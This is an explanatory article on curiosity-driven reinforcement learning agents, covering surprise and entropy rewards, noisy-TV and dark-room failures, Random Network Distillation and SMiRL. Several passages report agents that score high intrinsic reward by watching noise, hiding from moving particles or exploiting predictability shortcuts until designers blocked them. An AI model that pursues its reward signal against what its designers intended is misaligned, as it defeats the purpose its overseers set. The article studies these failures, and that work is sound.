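# Why curiosity-driven agents can settle in predictable states when observations are noisy or partial

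## What are curiosity-driven agents rewarded for, and what do their models predict?

Curiosity-driven agents are learning programs that compute their own reward. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, a designer usually supplies the reward, such as the score in a game. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) call this an extrinsic reward in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own experience and models. Designers use intrinsic rewards when a task score arrives too rarely to learn from, hoping the agent will still explore its surroundings or learn to control them. Many of these rewards depend on how well a learned model predicts the agent's observations. If the observations are noisy or show only part of the world, one kind of agent can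 earn high reward by watching noise, and another by staying where nothing happens.

### An agent in two rooms

Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, put an agent in a five-by-five grid with a wall down the middle. The left room is empty. In the right room, two coloured particles move and bounce off the walls. At each time step the agent can move one cell, do nothing, or "tag", which permanently stops a particle within view. Each run, or episode, lasts 100 steps and starts with the particles at random positions in the right room. A larger version has a fifteen-by-fifteen grid and five particles.

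The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it has observed so far. Learning adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode (many algorithms give later rewards somewhat less weight). At each step the agent receives an observation, here a small picture of the three by three block of cells around it. The hidden state is the full condition of the world, including both particles wherever they are. The world is partially observable because the picture omits most of the hidden state.

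From the far side of the empty room, the agent sees the same picture whether the particles are in the top corner or the bottom one. This is aliasing, where different hidden states produce the same observation. An agent that remembers seeing a particle three steps ago can assign probabilities to the cells the particle may have reached since. The agent's belief is its probability distribution over hidden states, given everything it has seen and done.

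One agent in the experiment, which was rewarded for observations that looked familiar, often went into the empty room and stayed there while the particles kept moving. Rhinehart and colleagues trained each method only three times from different random starts, so the exact frequencies aren't reliable, but the behaviour is easy to explain once surprise is defined numerically.

### Surprise and entropy

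If a model gave probability p to what the agent then observed, the surprise is −log₂ p bits. A model with the right odds for a fair coin gives heads and tails a probability of one half each, so every toss has a surprise of 1 bit. If the coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, and the model again has the right odds, the surprise is 0.15 bits for heads and 3.32 bits for tails. With the right odds for a coin that has heads on both sides, the surprise is always zero.

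Entropy is the average surprise when the model has the true probabilities: H = −Σ p log₂ p. It is 1 bit for the fair coin, 0.47 bits for the biased one (0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32) and 0 for the constant.

Entropy can also describe where an agent spends its time. A policy's visitation distribution is the share of time it spends in each state. Its entropy is low if the agent sits in one cell and high if the agent spreads its steps evenly. Emission entropy is how much the observation varies at random while the hidden state stays the same. It is zero for a blank wall and large for a television showing static. If we treat the agent's position in the two-room world as the state and the particles as noise, the busy room has high emission entropy and the empty room has none. Both quantities matter to any reward that depends on observations, because Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021) prove in *Explore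 and Control with Adversarial Surprise* that, in worlds without aliasing, the entropy of the observations is the sum of visitation entropy and emission entropy.

### Two kinds of model

Surprise is always measured relative to a model, and the field uses two kinds that can give completely different results. A forward model predicts the next observation or state from the current one and the action. A density model assigns each observation or state a probability based on past experience, regardless of the order of events. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) make this distinction explicit in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, since their method needs only a density model.

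Density models and forward models can assign different amounts of surprise to the same observation. If a lamp switches between on and off at every step, a density model gives each condition probability one half, so the lamp always yields 1 bit of surprise per step. A forward model soon learns the alternation, and its surprise falls to zero. An agent rewarded for familiarity therefore gains by switching the lamp off if its reward comes from a density model, but gains nothing if it comes from a good forward model. The models also differ on a quiet corner that the agent has entered once in a thousand steps. A density model fitted to those steps gives the corner about 10 bits of surprise, while a forward model predicts the step into it well from the neighbouring cell.

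Surprise also has two causes, whichever model is used to measure it. One is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, which more data can remove. The other is irreducible noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that no amount of further data would let the model predict. For example, suppose a model has wrongly learned nine-to-one odds for a fair coin. Its average surprise is 1.74 bits per toss. More tosses would correct the odds and remove the 0.74 bits due to ignorance, leaving 1 bit of irreducible noise.

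A single observation does not reveal whether an agent's surprise comes from ignorance or noise. For example, if a trick coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, its first toss carries 1 bit of surprise, the same as a fair coin's. The trick coin's bit comes entirely from not knowing which kind it is, so later tosses carry no surprise. The fair coin's bit is all noise, and every later toss carries another. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives the general rule as an identity, in which the information an agent expects to gain about how the world works equals the expected surprise of the next state minus the irreducible part of that surprise. On the first toss, this gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit for the trick coin and 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the fair coin. A reward equal to the total surprise would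 be the same for both coins on the first toss and higher for the fair coin from then on, even though the agent can learn nothing from the fair coin.

### Rewards for surprise and rewards for familiarity

Intrinsic rewards of this type fall into two families, and the sign in front of the surprise separates them.

A novelty-seeking agent is rewarded for observations that are unlikely under its model. The simplest version rewards prediction error, the difference between the forward model's prediction and what came next. A second version rewards rarity. Bellemare and colleagues compute a "pseudo-count" from how much a density model's probability for an image rises after the model is trained on that image once more. If the probability rises from 1/10 to 2/11, the pseudo-count is one, just as if the agent had seen that image once in ten frames. Their bonus was 0.05 divided by the square root of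 the pseudo-count (plus a small constant), which is about 0.05 for a pseudo-count of one and about 0.005 for a pseudo-count of 100. A third version rewards the entropy of the overall visitation distribution, which encourages the agent to spread its time over many states.

A surprise-minimising agent is rewarded for observations that are likely under its density model. Its reward at each step is log p(o), the negative of the surprise.

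The sign of the reward determines which room scores higher, as a made-up example in the two-room world shows. Suppose the view in the empty room is always the same picture, and the view in the busy room is one of eight equally frequent pictures. If an agent stays in one room until its density model has learned that room's frequencies, its familiarity reward is then 0 per step in the empty room or −3 per step in the busy one. Over a 100-step episode, the totals are 0 for the empty room and −300 for the busy one. With the sign reversed, they are 0 and 300.

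Each family fails in a characteristic way. A noisy TV is a source of endless random observations. A novelty-seeking agent keeps watching it because the static never repeats, so the reward never runs out. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes a TV that is already on from one that the agent can switch on with a remote control, which lets the agent produce noise itself.

A dark room is a state with the lowest emission entropy, where a surprise-minimising agent can earn high reward by staying. The term covers any unchanging state, whether or not it is literally dark. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how such an agent finds a region without random dynamics and then fails to seek further experience.

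Whether an agent should be rewarded for seeking surprise or for avoiding it depends on the environment. Furutanpey and Dustdar illustrate this with two ten-by-ten grids. In the first, the agent should catch butterflies that fly about at random. Each catch removes a source of surprise, which suits a surprise-minimising agent, whereas an agent rewarded for prediction error follows the random flight. In the second, a maze where only the agent moves, the agent should find the exit. A surprise-minimising agent can meet its objective there by standing still, so the agent needs a reward for information to make progress.

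### Why better learning does not help

An agent that stays in a dark room or in front of a noisy TV is collecting plenty of the intrinsic reward it was trained to maximise, so these failures are not poor learning that more training might cure. In the two-room world, the designers hoped the agent would find the particles and stop them. But the familiarity reward depends only on the agent's current view, so particles outside it don't lower the reward. The agent can therefore do well by hiding from the particles, and a better optimiser would, if anything, learn to hide sooner.

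In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) give the cleanest evidence for this in novelty-seeking agents, because they leave out learning and calculate exactly which policies maximise each reward. Their test world is a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first action, either inspecting or playing, is permanent. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the machine's display then turns off. If it plays, the display stays on and shows random digits and colours, whose probabilities the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm either way.

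Inspection is, in a strict sense, the better way to explore. After inspecting, an agent can toss coins according to the known rule to produce observations with the same statistics as the display's. If it plays instead, it can never recover the answer it skipped, because however long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring later. Yet when the reward equals the surprise of each observation, every optimal policy plays, whatever the discount rate. With a count-based bonus of the kind Bellemare and colleagues introduced, every optimal policy plays whenever the scoring period is at least 64 steps.

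Because Viteri and colleagues designed the alarm world to separate varied observations from useful ones, it is not evidence of how often the two differ in practice. They also say that their results concern optimal policies, not what an agent might learn during training. The proof does show that competence alone does not fix the problem, at least for these rewards in this world.

### From 1991 to the present

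In a review of his own work, Schmidhuber (2010) dates the first version of prediction-error reward to 1990. A neural network served as the world model, and the controller received an intrinsic reward proportional to the model's errors. *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) published the scheme the following year. Curiosity is the reward for situations the model predicts badly. Boredom follows as the model learns, because its errors shrink, the reward shrinks with them, and the controller moves on.

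Rewarding an agent for its model's prediction errors has a flaw, because those errors do not shrink where the world is random. Schmidhuber (1991) pointed this out himself in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, noting that the controller would concentrate on the parts of its environment that are "inherently unpredictable". He proposed rewarding improvement in the model's reliability instead, so that pure noise would soon yield no reward, since the model never improves on it. In a test world of 100 states that reacted partly at random, this made the prediction error on the learnable reactions fall up to ten times faster than under random search. The test world was small and random search is a weak baseline, but the distinction between rewarding errors and rewarding improvement has lasted.

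*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) describes both failures. An agent that always stays in the dark has a dull, perfectly compressible history, while no program can compress the history of an agent in front of a screen of white noise. Schmidhuber wanted to reward neither agent and again proposed rewarding progress.

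Researchers used deep learning to apply novelty-seeking methods to video games. In 2016 Bellemare and colleagues computed their rarity bonus from raw pixels in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which most earlier agents scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames, their agent could consistently get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues introduced a curiosity reward based on the error of a forward model. In 2018 Burda and colleagues introduced Random Network Distillation, which rewards the agent for errors in predicting the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network. These successes came mostly in games with little randomness on the screen. When Fickinger and colleagues tested Random Network Distillation in noisy environments in 2021, the agent explored poorly.

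The surprise-minimising family originated separately, in neuroscience, with Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which holds that living things keep themselves in states they find unsurprising. Its defenders answered the dark-room problem early on by arguing that surprise is relative to the creature's model, and that most creatures would find a dark room very surprising. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* repeats this argument. Berseth and colleagues turned the principle into a practical learning algorithm, SMiRL, first circulated in 2019 and published in 2021. They intended it for unstable environments, where disorder increases if the agent does nothing.

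Since then, much of the work has gone into agents that can either seek or avoid surprise, or that separate ignorance from noise before rewarding either. The older problem also arises in new settings. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), which covers agents built on language models, still lists the noisy TV as the well-known weakness of rewarding surprise.

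## Why does a reward on observations depend on how noisy each place looks?

An agent's observations vary because it moves between places that look different and because some places change in appearance even while the agent stays put. A reward for surprise or familiarity doesn't distinguish between these sources of variation, so an agent can often gain more by picking a noisy or a quiet place than by changing how widely it roams.

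### Splitting observation entropy in two

The calculation is simplest if each observation could have come from only one hidden state. A world with this property is called a block MDP. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of an agent whose actions change the state of its world. In a block MDP, the same state can still produce different observations at different times.

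Fickinger and colleagues, who needed the result for a training game between two policies called Adversarial Surprise, prove it in a few lines. Let μ(s) be the share of time the agent spends in state s, and let p(o|s) be the probability of observation o in that state. Only one state can produce o, so the overall probability of seeing o is μ(s) × p(o|s). The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the surprise of o under the true probabilities has two parts:

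−log₂ [μ(s) p(o|s)] = −log₂ μ(s) − log₂ p(o|s)

Now average over everything the agent sees. The left side becomes the observation entropy, H(o). The first term on the right becomes the entropy of the visitation distribution, H(s). The last term becomes the emission entropy of each state, h(s), weighted by the time the agent spends there:

H(o) = H(s) + Σ μ(s) h(s)

A designer who wants exploration cares about H(s), but an agent rewarded for H(o) can raise its reward through either term.

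### A world of four rooms

Suppose three rooms are quiet, each with its own fixed picture. The fourth room is noisy and shows one of 100 equally likely images at every step, none of which appears in the other rooms. The noisy room has an emission entropy of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and the quiet rooms have an emission entropy of zero. The table compares five ways of spending time in this world, with all entropies in bits.

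| Time spent | Visitation entropy | Average emission entropy | Observation entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time in all four rooms | 2.00 | 1.66 | 3.66 |
| 100/103 in the noisy room, 1/103 in each quiet room | 0.24 | 6.45 | 6.69 |
| All in the noisy room | 0 | 6.64 | 6.64 |
| Equal time in the three quiet rooms | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |
| All in one quiet room | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row has the highest observation entropy that any way of spending time can reach. To see why, give each state the weight w(s) = 2^h(s), and let W be the sum of the weights. Rearranging the formula gives

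H(o) = log₂ W − Σ μ(s) log₂ [μ(s) ÷ (w(s)/W)]

The sum is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. H(o) is therefore highest when μ(s) = w(s)/W, which means the agent spends time in each state in proportion to the state's weight. With natural logarithms the weight is exp(h), which has the same value.

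In the four-room world the weights are 1, 1, 1 and 100, so the maximiser spends 100/103 of its time, about 97%, in the noisy room. It then sees all 103 images equally often, which is the most varied mix possible in this world. Its reward is only 0.04 bits per step higher than that of an agent that never leaves the noisy room, a difference that a learning agent with imperfect reward estimates might not detect.

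Because the weights are exponential, modest noise is enough to dominate. Ten pixels that flicker on and off independently have 10 bits of emission entropy, so a room containing them has 1,024 times the weight of a quiet one. With twenty, the ratio exceeds a million. The visitation entropy, by contrast, cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of states, which is 2 bits for four rooms.

The same weights appear in an example by Viteri and colleagues, who study an objective that adds up the randomness of an agent's actions and of the states that follow. The agent chooses once between reading, whose result is fixed in advance but unknown to the agent, and a noise option with 1 bit of randomness. Reading has weight 1 and noise has weight 2, so the best policy reads only one time in three, even though reading is the option that would teach the agent something.

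Minimising observation entropy is easier to solve. The average emission entropy can't fall below that of the quietest state, and the visitation entropy can't fall below zero. An agent reaches both limits by spending all its time in the quietest state, a "dark room". In the example, it stays in one quiet room, because touring all three would give an observation entropy of 1.58 bits per step, even though nothing random happens in any of them.

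The two optima also react differently to small differences between rooms. If one room has 0.01 bits more emission entropy than another, the optimal maximiser spends about 0.7% more time there than in the other, while the optimal minimiser avoids it completely. A minimiser that settles in the noisier room is still close to optimal, since it loses only 0.01 bits per step.

Whether spending 97% of the time in one room is a failure depends on what we count as a state. We could describe the same world as having 103 states, one for each image, with no emission entropy. The maximiser would then visit every state equally often, which is perfect exploration by that measure. Its behaviour and reward are identical under both descriptions. The reward does not encode the designer's view that the rooms are places and the images are noise.

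### Limits on movement

These optima assume that the agent can choose any visitation distribution. Real agents have to walk between rooms, start where the designer puts them, and sometimes slip or get pushed. An agent that starts each 100-step episode in the noisy room, ten steps from the door, must spend at least a tenth of its time there. If the doors between rooms open only one way, the agent may also be unable to achieve the 97% distribution.

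The contrast between spreading out and concentrating partly holds under these limits. If an agent behaves one way in some episodes and another way in the rest, the entropy of all its observations is at least as high as the lower of the two entropies it would get by always behaving the same way. Mixing therefore never helps an agent that minimises entropy, but it often helps one that maximises it. However, the limits can change which place is best. A minimiser may prefer a slightly noisy room nearby to a noiseless one at the end of a long, varied corridor, especially in short episodes.

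Visitation entropy also depends on whether we measure it over many episodes or within each one. An agent that picks one of the four rooms uniformly at random at the start of each episode, then stays there, has 2 bits of visitation entropy over many episodes and zero within each one. Fickinger and colleagues restart their density model at the start of each episode, so it contains no data from earlier episodes.

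### What the agent's own model adds

So far the surprise has used the true probabilities of the observations. A real agent has to use a learned model instead. If d(o) is the true share of steps that show observation o, and q(o) is the model's probability for it, then the average surprise is

−Σ d(o) log₂ q(o) = H(o) + Σ d(o) log₂ [d(o)/q(o)]

The last sum is also a KL divergence, between the true frequencies and the model's. It measures how badly the model fits what the agent sees. For the fair coin, where the model wrongly learned nine-to-one odds, it is the 0.74 bits due to ignorance.

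This misfit term can reverse the order in which an agent prefers two places. Suppose one room has two lamps that are always both on or both off, at random. The two possible images are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit. A model that treats the lamps as unrelated gives each of the four combinations a probability of one quarter, so its average surprise is 2 bits. In a second room the lamps are unrelated, with one on half the time and the other a quarter of the time. The entropy there is 1.81 bits, and the model fits perfectly, so its average surprise is also 1.81 bits. A surprise-minimising agent with this model prefers the second room, even though it is noisier. Which place the agent prefers therefore depends on the model's design, because the design determines which mistakes the model makes.

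A density model can also fit badly because it describes past behaviour. A room without noise is surprising under the model if the agent has rarely been there, as with the quiet corner that an agent had entered only once. A surprise-minimising agent therefore has a reason to stay where it has spent most of its time. In the four-room world, the exact minimiser could choose any of the three quiet rooms, so chance events early in training may determine which one the agent chooses.

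A badly fitting model is a bigger danger for novelty-seeking agents than for surprise-minimising ones, because average surprise is never lower than the true entropy of the observations. If an agent gets its average surprise down to half a bit, its observations have an entropy of at most half a bit. But high average surprise doesn't guarantee high entropy, since the agent may be in a simple place that it models badly.

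### Do prediction-error methods maximise observation entropy?

Fickinger and colleagues apply the 97% type of result to Random Network Distillation (RND), but they assume without proof that an RND agent maximises observation entropy. The way RND works gives reason to doubt this. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), the reward is the squared error that a "predictor" network makes as it learns to reproduce the output of a fixed random network, called the "target", for each observation.

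Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little training data, randomness in what is being predicted, a model that lacks the necessary information or flexibility, and training that fails to find the best fit. They chose the target network to remove the second and third. The target always gives the same output for a given image, so even an image of static has one correct answer, which the predictor can learn.

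In the four-room world, an RND agent therefore has no lasting reason to prefer the noisy room, because the reward is close to zero everywhere once its predictor has learned the target's output for all 103 images. An agent rewarded for the surprise of a good forward model does have a lasting reason. That model predicts which room comes next but can't predict which of the 100 images the noisy room will show, so the surprise stays at 6.64 bits per step there and falls to zero elsewhere. The best policy is to stay in the noisy room all the time. The exponential weights apply only to an agent rewarded for surprise under a density model that keeps up with its behaviour.

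Recent theory supports this reading of RND. In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, RND's expected squared error matches the variance of a deep ensemble, up to a constant factor. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starts, and its variance shows how much they disagree. The disagreement vanishes on the training examples and persists where data are lacking, so it measures ignorance and has no term for emission entropy. Practical networks are finite, however, and their training never fully converges while the agent keeps moving.

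Noise can still attract an RND agent if the supply of images is practically endless, because most of them will be new to the predictor. How long the attraction lasts depends on how well training on some images of static carries over to others. Burda and colleagues tested this kind of carry-over on handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, plus a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on unseen examples of that digit fell as they included more of that digit in training. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that there is no general formula for how fast the error falls in an agent, because that depends on the details of network training.

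Fickinger and colleagues found that RND agents explored poorly in worlds of four rooms, some empty and others containing lights that changed colour at random. They attribute this to the lights. The result is consistent with attraction to noise but doesn't test the exponential weights, because they counted how many rooms each agent visited, not what share of its time it spent in each. They also ran each method six times and plotted the best three runs, so RND's poor exploration isn't due to a few unlucky runs, but the plots can't show how often it occurs.

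*Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2019) offers another way to connect prediction error with entropy, by describing exploration as a game between a policy and a density model. The policy learns to reach states that the model rates as unlikely, while the model learns to fit the states visited. If the model is flexible enough to fit every policy, the solution of the game is the policy with the highest visitation entropy. Methods such as RND play a similar game, but the policy and the model each adapt only to the latest version of the other. The policy moves to whatever is currently unfamiliar, the model learns those states, and the policy moves elsewhere. The agent may visit everything over the course of training, although no single policy explores well. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*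 (2026) also classes RND as a less direct way of spreading an agent's visits, with a novelty signal that changes over time.

Lee and colleagues checked this in a small grid where they could compute the models and policies exactly, which ruled out approximation errors. Two hallways crossed at a "noisy TV" cell, where the agent's actions had unusually random outcomes. Without averaging over past policies and models, the policy swung between the left and right halves of the grid. With averaging, their method spread its time evenly over the states, while agents rewarded for prediction errors or low visit counts spent too much time at the noisy cell. The noise affected where the agent went next, not how a state looked, so the experiment is evidence about random movement more than about emission entropy.

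### When different states look the same

Many worlds break the assumption that each observation identifies its state. The formula then needs one more term. The uncertainty about state and observation together is H(s) + H(o|s), where H(o|s) is the average emission entropy. Counting in the other order, it is also H(o) + H(s|o), where H(s|o) is the average uncertainty that remains about the state after seeing one observation. Setting the two equal gives

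H(o) = H(s) + H(o|s) − H(s|o)

The new term measures aliasing. In a block MDP it is zero, and the earlier formula returns.

Aliasing can prevent exploration from raising observation entropy at all. An agent that roams evenly among ten identical-looking rooms has a visitation entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The rooms have no emission entropy, and a single view leaves all 3.32 bits of uncertainty about which room the agent is in. The observation entropy is therefore 3.32 + 0 − 3.32 = 0, the same as for an agent that never moves. Whether the reward is for observation entropy or for familiarity, the agent earns the same amount by roaming these rooms as by staying in one.

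Aliasing can also strengthen the agent's preference for noisy places. If the pictures in the three quiet rooms of the earlier example were among the noisy room's 100 images, visiting those rooms would add no new images, and the maximiser's share of time in the noisy room would rise from 97% to 100%.

*How to Explore with Belief* (Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rescue robot that has to cover unknown ground to find an injured person. The robot could raise the entropy of its observations by standing still and turning its camera in every direction. The designer wants to maximise the entropy of the robot's position, but the robot never observes its position directly.

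Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs*, ask when observation entropy is nevertheless a usable stand-in for state entropy (a POMDP is a partially observable MDP). In the worst case the two can differ by the logarithm of the number of states or of observations, whichever is larger. Their most useful bound is

H(s) ≥ H(o) − H(o|s)

This bound follows from the aliasing formula because H(s|o) is never negative. If an agent's observations have 5 bits of entropy and its surroundings contribute 1 bit of noise on average, its visits must have at least 4 bits of entropy. The bound keeps a designer from mistaking noise for exploration, but it captures little of the exploration that aliasing hides. For the ten identical rooms, it gives only H(s) ≥ 0.

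They also state two bounds based on the observation matrix, a table of each observation's probability in each state. The upper bound says that state entropy exceeds observation entropy by at most the logarithm of the matrix's largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. This fails for the ten identical rooms, where the largest singular value is √10, so the bound allows a gap of 1.66 bits but the true gap is 3.32. The proof leaves out a factor of two in one definition of entropy. Restoring it would cover this example, but the proof's last step also holds only in the limit where the agent spends nearly all its time in one state. The lower bound uses the reciprocal of every entry in the matrix, so it is uninformative if any observation is impossible in any state, as is always the case in a block MDP with more than one state.

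An agent can't use the sound bound directly, because the average emission entropy depends on which hidden states the agent has visited. Zamboni and colleagues proposed a substitute for cases where the designer knows the observation matrix, for example from a sensor's specifications. The agent maximises the observation entropy minus β times an ambiguity penalty, which is high for observations that many states could have produced.

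The paper presents this objective as a lower bound on state entropy, after adding a constant, but the proof applies the singular-value bound in the wrong direction. In the four-room world, for example, an agent that stays in the noisy room has a state entropy of zero, while the supposed lower bound is above 6.5 bits. The penalty is close to zero there because each image, however random, shows which room the agent is in, so an agent trained on this objective would still stay in the noisy room.

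Despite the faulty proof, the objective helped in one of Zamboni and colleagues' experiments. The agent moved through a grid of 44 cells, with rooms joined by narrow corridors, and each observation was a cell near its true position. They trained every method 16 times and compared it with an ideal agent trained on the true states. When the observations were usually close to the true position, maximising observation entropy worked almost as well as the ideal. When they were much noisier, it did much worse, and the penalty didn't close the gap. In a third version, the agent could reach a cell containing "glasses", after which every observation was exact. With the penalty, the agent sought out reliable observations more often, and its visits were spread more like the ideal agent's. In another grid with one reliable room, the penalty changed the order in which the agent explored but not the overall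 result.

The penalty probably worked with the glasses because sensor error that shifts a reading to a neighbouring cell makes observations both noisy and ambiguous. Penalising ambiguity therefore discourages noise as well. Static on a screen is noisy but not ambiguous, so the results support the method for blurred position sensors but not as a general solution to noisy TVs.

For a surprise-minimising agent, aliasing makes many more situations as attractive as a dark room, including the empty room in the two-room world. If the agent stopped the particles and stayed beside them, its view would then also be constant and its observation entropy would be zero. The steps needed to reach that state are the only difference in reward between looking away and controlling the particles, and they favour looking away.

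## When does seeking predictability produce skill, and when does it produce hiding?

An agent that minimises the entropy of its observations settles in the most predictable state it can reach, but in some environments it must keep acting to stay in such a state. In Tetris, new pieces fall whatever the player does, and the board stays tidy only if the player keeps clearing rows. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) describes a surprise-minimising agent designed for such environments. The agent learned to play Tetris well without any reward from the game. It also learned ways to make its observations predictable without skill, until the designers blocked them.

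### How SMiRL computes its reward

SMiRL stands for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning". At the start of each episode, the density model has only the first state to go on. Each step then has three parts:

1. The policy chooses an action, and the world moves to a new state.
2. The agent receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the density model gave to the new state.
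3. The agent adds the state to its history and refits the density model to everything it has seen in the episode.

After each batch of experience, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The density model starts over in the next episode.

Because the density model changes at every step, the same picture can earn different rewards at different times. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the reward rule stays fixed. Berseth and colleagues satisfy this assumption by giving the policy the density model's parameters and the time step, as well as the state.

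Suppose the model records only the share of steps in which a lamp has been on. If the lamp was on in 3 of the first 4 steps, the share is 0.75, and one more "on" raises it to 0.80. If it was on in 30 of the first 40, the share is also 0.75, but one more "on" raises it only to 0.756. The policy therefore needs both the share and the time step as inputs to account for how its actions affect later rewards. With both, the reward is a fixed function of the policy's inputs and the next state.

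This set-up lets the agent accept surprise now in exchange for less surprise later. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that stands outside in changing weather and can build a shelter. As a made-up example of the trade-off, suppose the robot sees one of eight equally likely pictures at each step outside and always sees the same ninth picture inside. The density model starts with a count of one for each of the nine pictures.

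After ten steps outside, one more step there has an average surprise of 3.2 bits. The first step inside has a surprise of 4.2 bits, the second 3.3 and the third 2.8. By the fourth step, the total surprise from going inside is lower than from staying out. Over 90 steps, the totals are about 67 bits inside and 280 bits outside. A policy that looked only one step ahead would never go in. In an earlier draft of their paper, Berseth and colleagues describe the longer-term strategy as visiting new states to make them more familiar.

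Berseth and colleagues justify SMiRL's reward on the grounds that average surprise is never lower than the true entropy of the states the agent might be in at each time step. This is guaranteed only if the model is chosen independently of the state it scores, but SMiRL fits its model to states from the same episode. The reward therefore penalises variety within an episode but not between episodes.

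### What the agents learned

The Tetris board was four cells wide and ten high, with pieces made of three squares. SMiRL's density model recorded how often each cell had been full. An agent that clears rows keeps most cells empty most of the time, which makes the board easy to predict. After 3,000 rounds of training, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly and no longer lost, doing as well as an agent trained with a penalty for losing. Berseth and colleagues also trained two novelty-seeking agents, one using RND and the other using Pathak and colleagues' forward-model curiosity. Both built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their scores got worse as training went on.

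The results were similar in two scenarios based on the shooting game Doom. In TakeCover, the agent moves left and right while enemies throw fireballs, and in DefendTheLine it can also shoot. The SMiRL agent learned to dodge the fireballs, whose explosions are rare and change much of the picture. The novelty-seeking agents took more damage as they trained. Berseth and colleagues repeated the Tetris and Doom experiments with six random starts.

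They also tested a simulated two-legged robot, with twelve random starts. In one task, the robot began by sliding towards a cliff. In another, it stood on a platform moving backwards at one metre per second. In the third, it balanced on a pedestal while random forces pushed it and boxes flew at it. SMiRL reduced the share of episodes with a fall in all three tasks. The novelty-seeking agents fell in a greater variety of ways, because they jumped off the cliff and the pedestal and rolled around on the moving platform.

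The familiarity reward can also supplement a task reward. When Berseth and colleagues added it to the task reward in DefendTheLine and in a walking task, the agents learned much faster and the walker fell less often. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) describes a similar combination in a simulation of energy pricing. The best weight found by tuning the familiarity reward was about 0.12, and energy use was steadier than with the task reward alone.

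In all of these tasks, the designers wanted something close to stability, such as a low stack of blocks or a robot that stays upright. The experiments are good evidence that a familiarity reward can teach such skills, but they provide much less evidence about tasks where success means changing things.

### Worlds that disorder themselves

Berseth and colleagues chose environments where a passive agent sees constant change. In the earlier draft, they acknowledge that without such disruption "mere inaction" would satisfy the reward. A novelty-seeking agent is in the opposite position, since it has to act to find variety unless the world is already changing around it.

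To measure how far a world disorders itself, Berseth and colleagues compared the entropy of the states seen by a SMiRL agent, an RND agent and a random policy. In a stable world, SMiRL should end up only slightly below the random policy, while RND should end up well above it. In an unstable world, RND should be close to random and SMiRL far below. They add the two differences to get a "relative entropy gap":

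gap = (RND − random) + (SMiRL − random)

A negative gap means SMiRL lowered the entropy by more than RND raised it. The table gives the gaps for three of the paper's tasks and six Atari games. They are recomputed from the raw entropies, each an average of three runs.

| Game | Random policy's entropy | RND minus random | SMiRL minus random | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefendTheLine | 19.9 | −0.3 | −43.3 | −43.6 |
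| Tetris | 17.1 | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| TakeCover | −5.9 | 1.2 | −7.3 | −6.1 |
| Assault | 181.8 | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| Space Invaders | 206.5 | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Carnival | 130.8 | 20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| River Raid | 269.1 | −4.7 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| Gravitar | 167.8 | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 180.0 | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

The published gaps differ slightly in three rows: −43.4 for DefendTheLine, −8.5 for TakeCover and 0.3 for River Raid. The TakeCover figure comes from counting RND's 1.2 increase in entropy as a decrease. The appendix also lists the first three gaps in the wrong order, so DefendTheLine's −43.4 appears under Tetris. None of these corrections makes a negative gap positive.

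The three tasks fit the description of an unstable world well, as RND barely differs from the random policy in any of them. The Atari results are more mixed. Berseth and colleagues conclude that most Atari games lack a clear negative gap and that SMiRL should do poorly on them. Yet three of the six games in the table have negative gaps, and the gap in Assault is the largest of all. The sizes are also hard to compare between games, because they depend on the format of the pictures and the type of density model. (With continuous values, entropy can even be negative, as in TakeCover.)

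Adding the two differences can also hide how each agent affected entropy. In Gravitar, SMiRL lowered the entropy by 26.5, more than twice as much as in Tetris, but the gap is positive because RND raised it by more. In River Raid, the SMiRL agent had higher entropy than the random policy. A successful minimiser would have had entropy no higher than the random policy's, so either training or the density model must have failed, and we can't use the gap to judge whether the game is stable.

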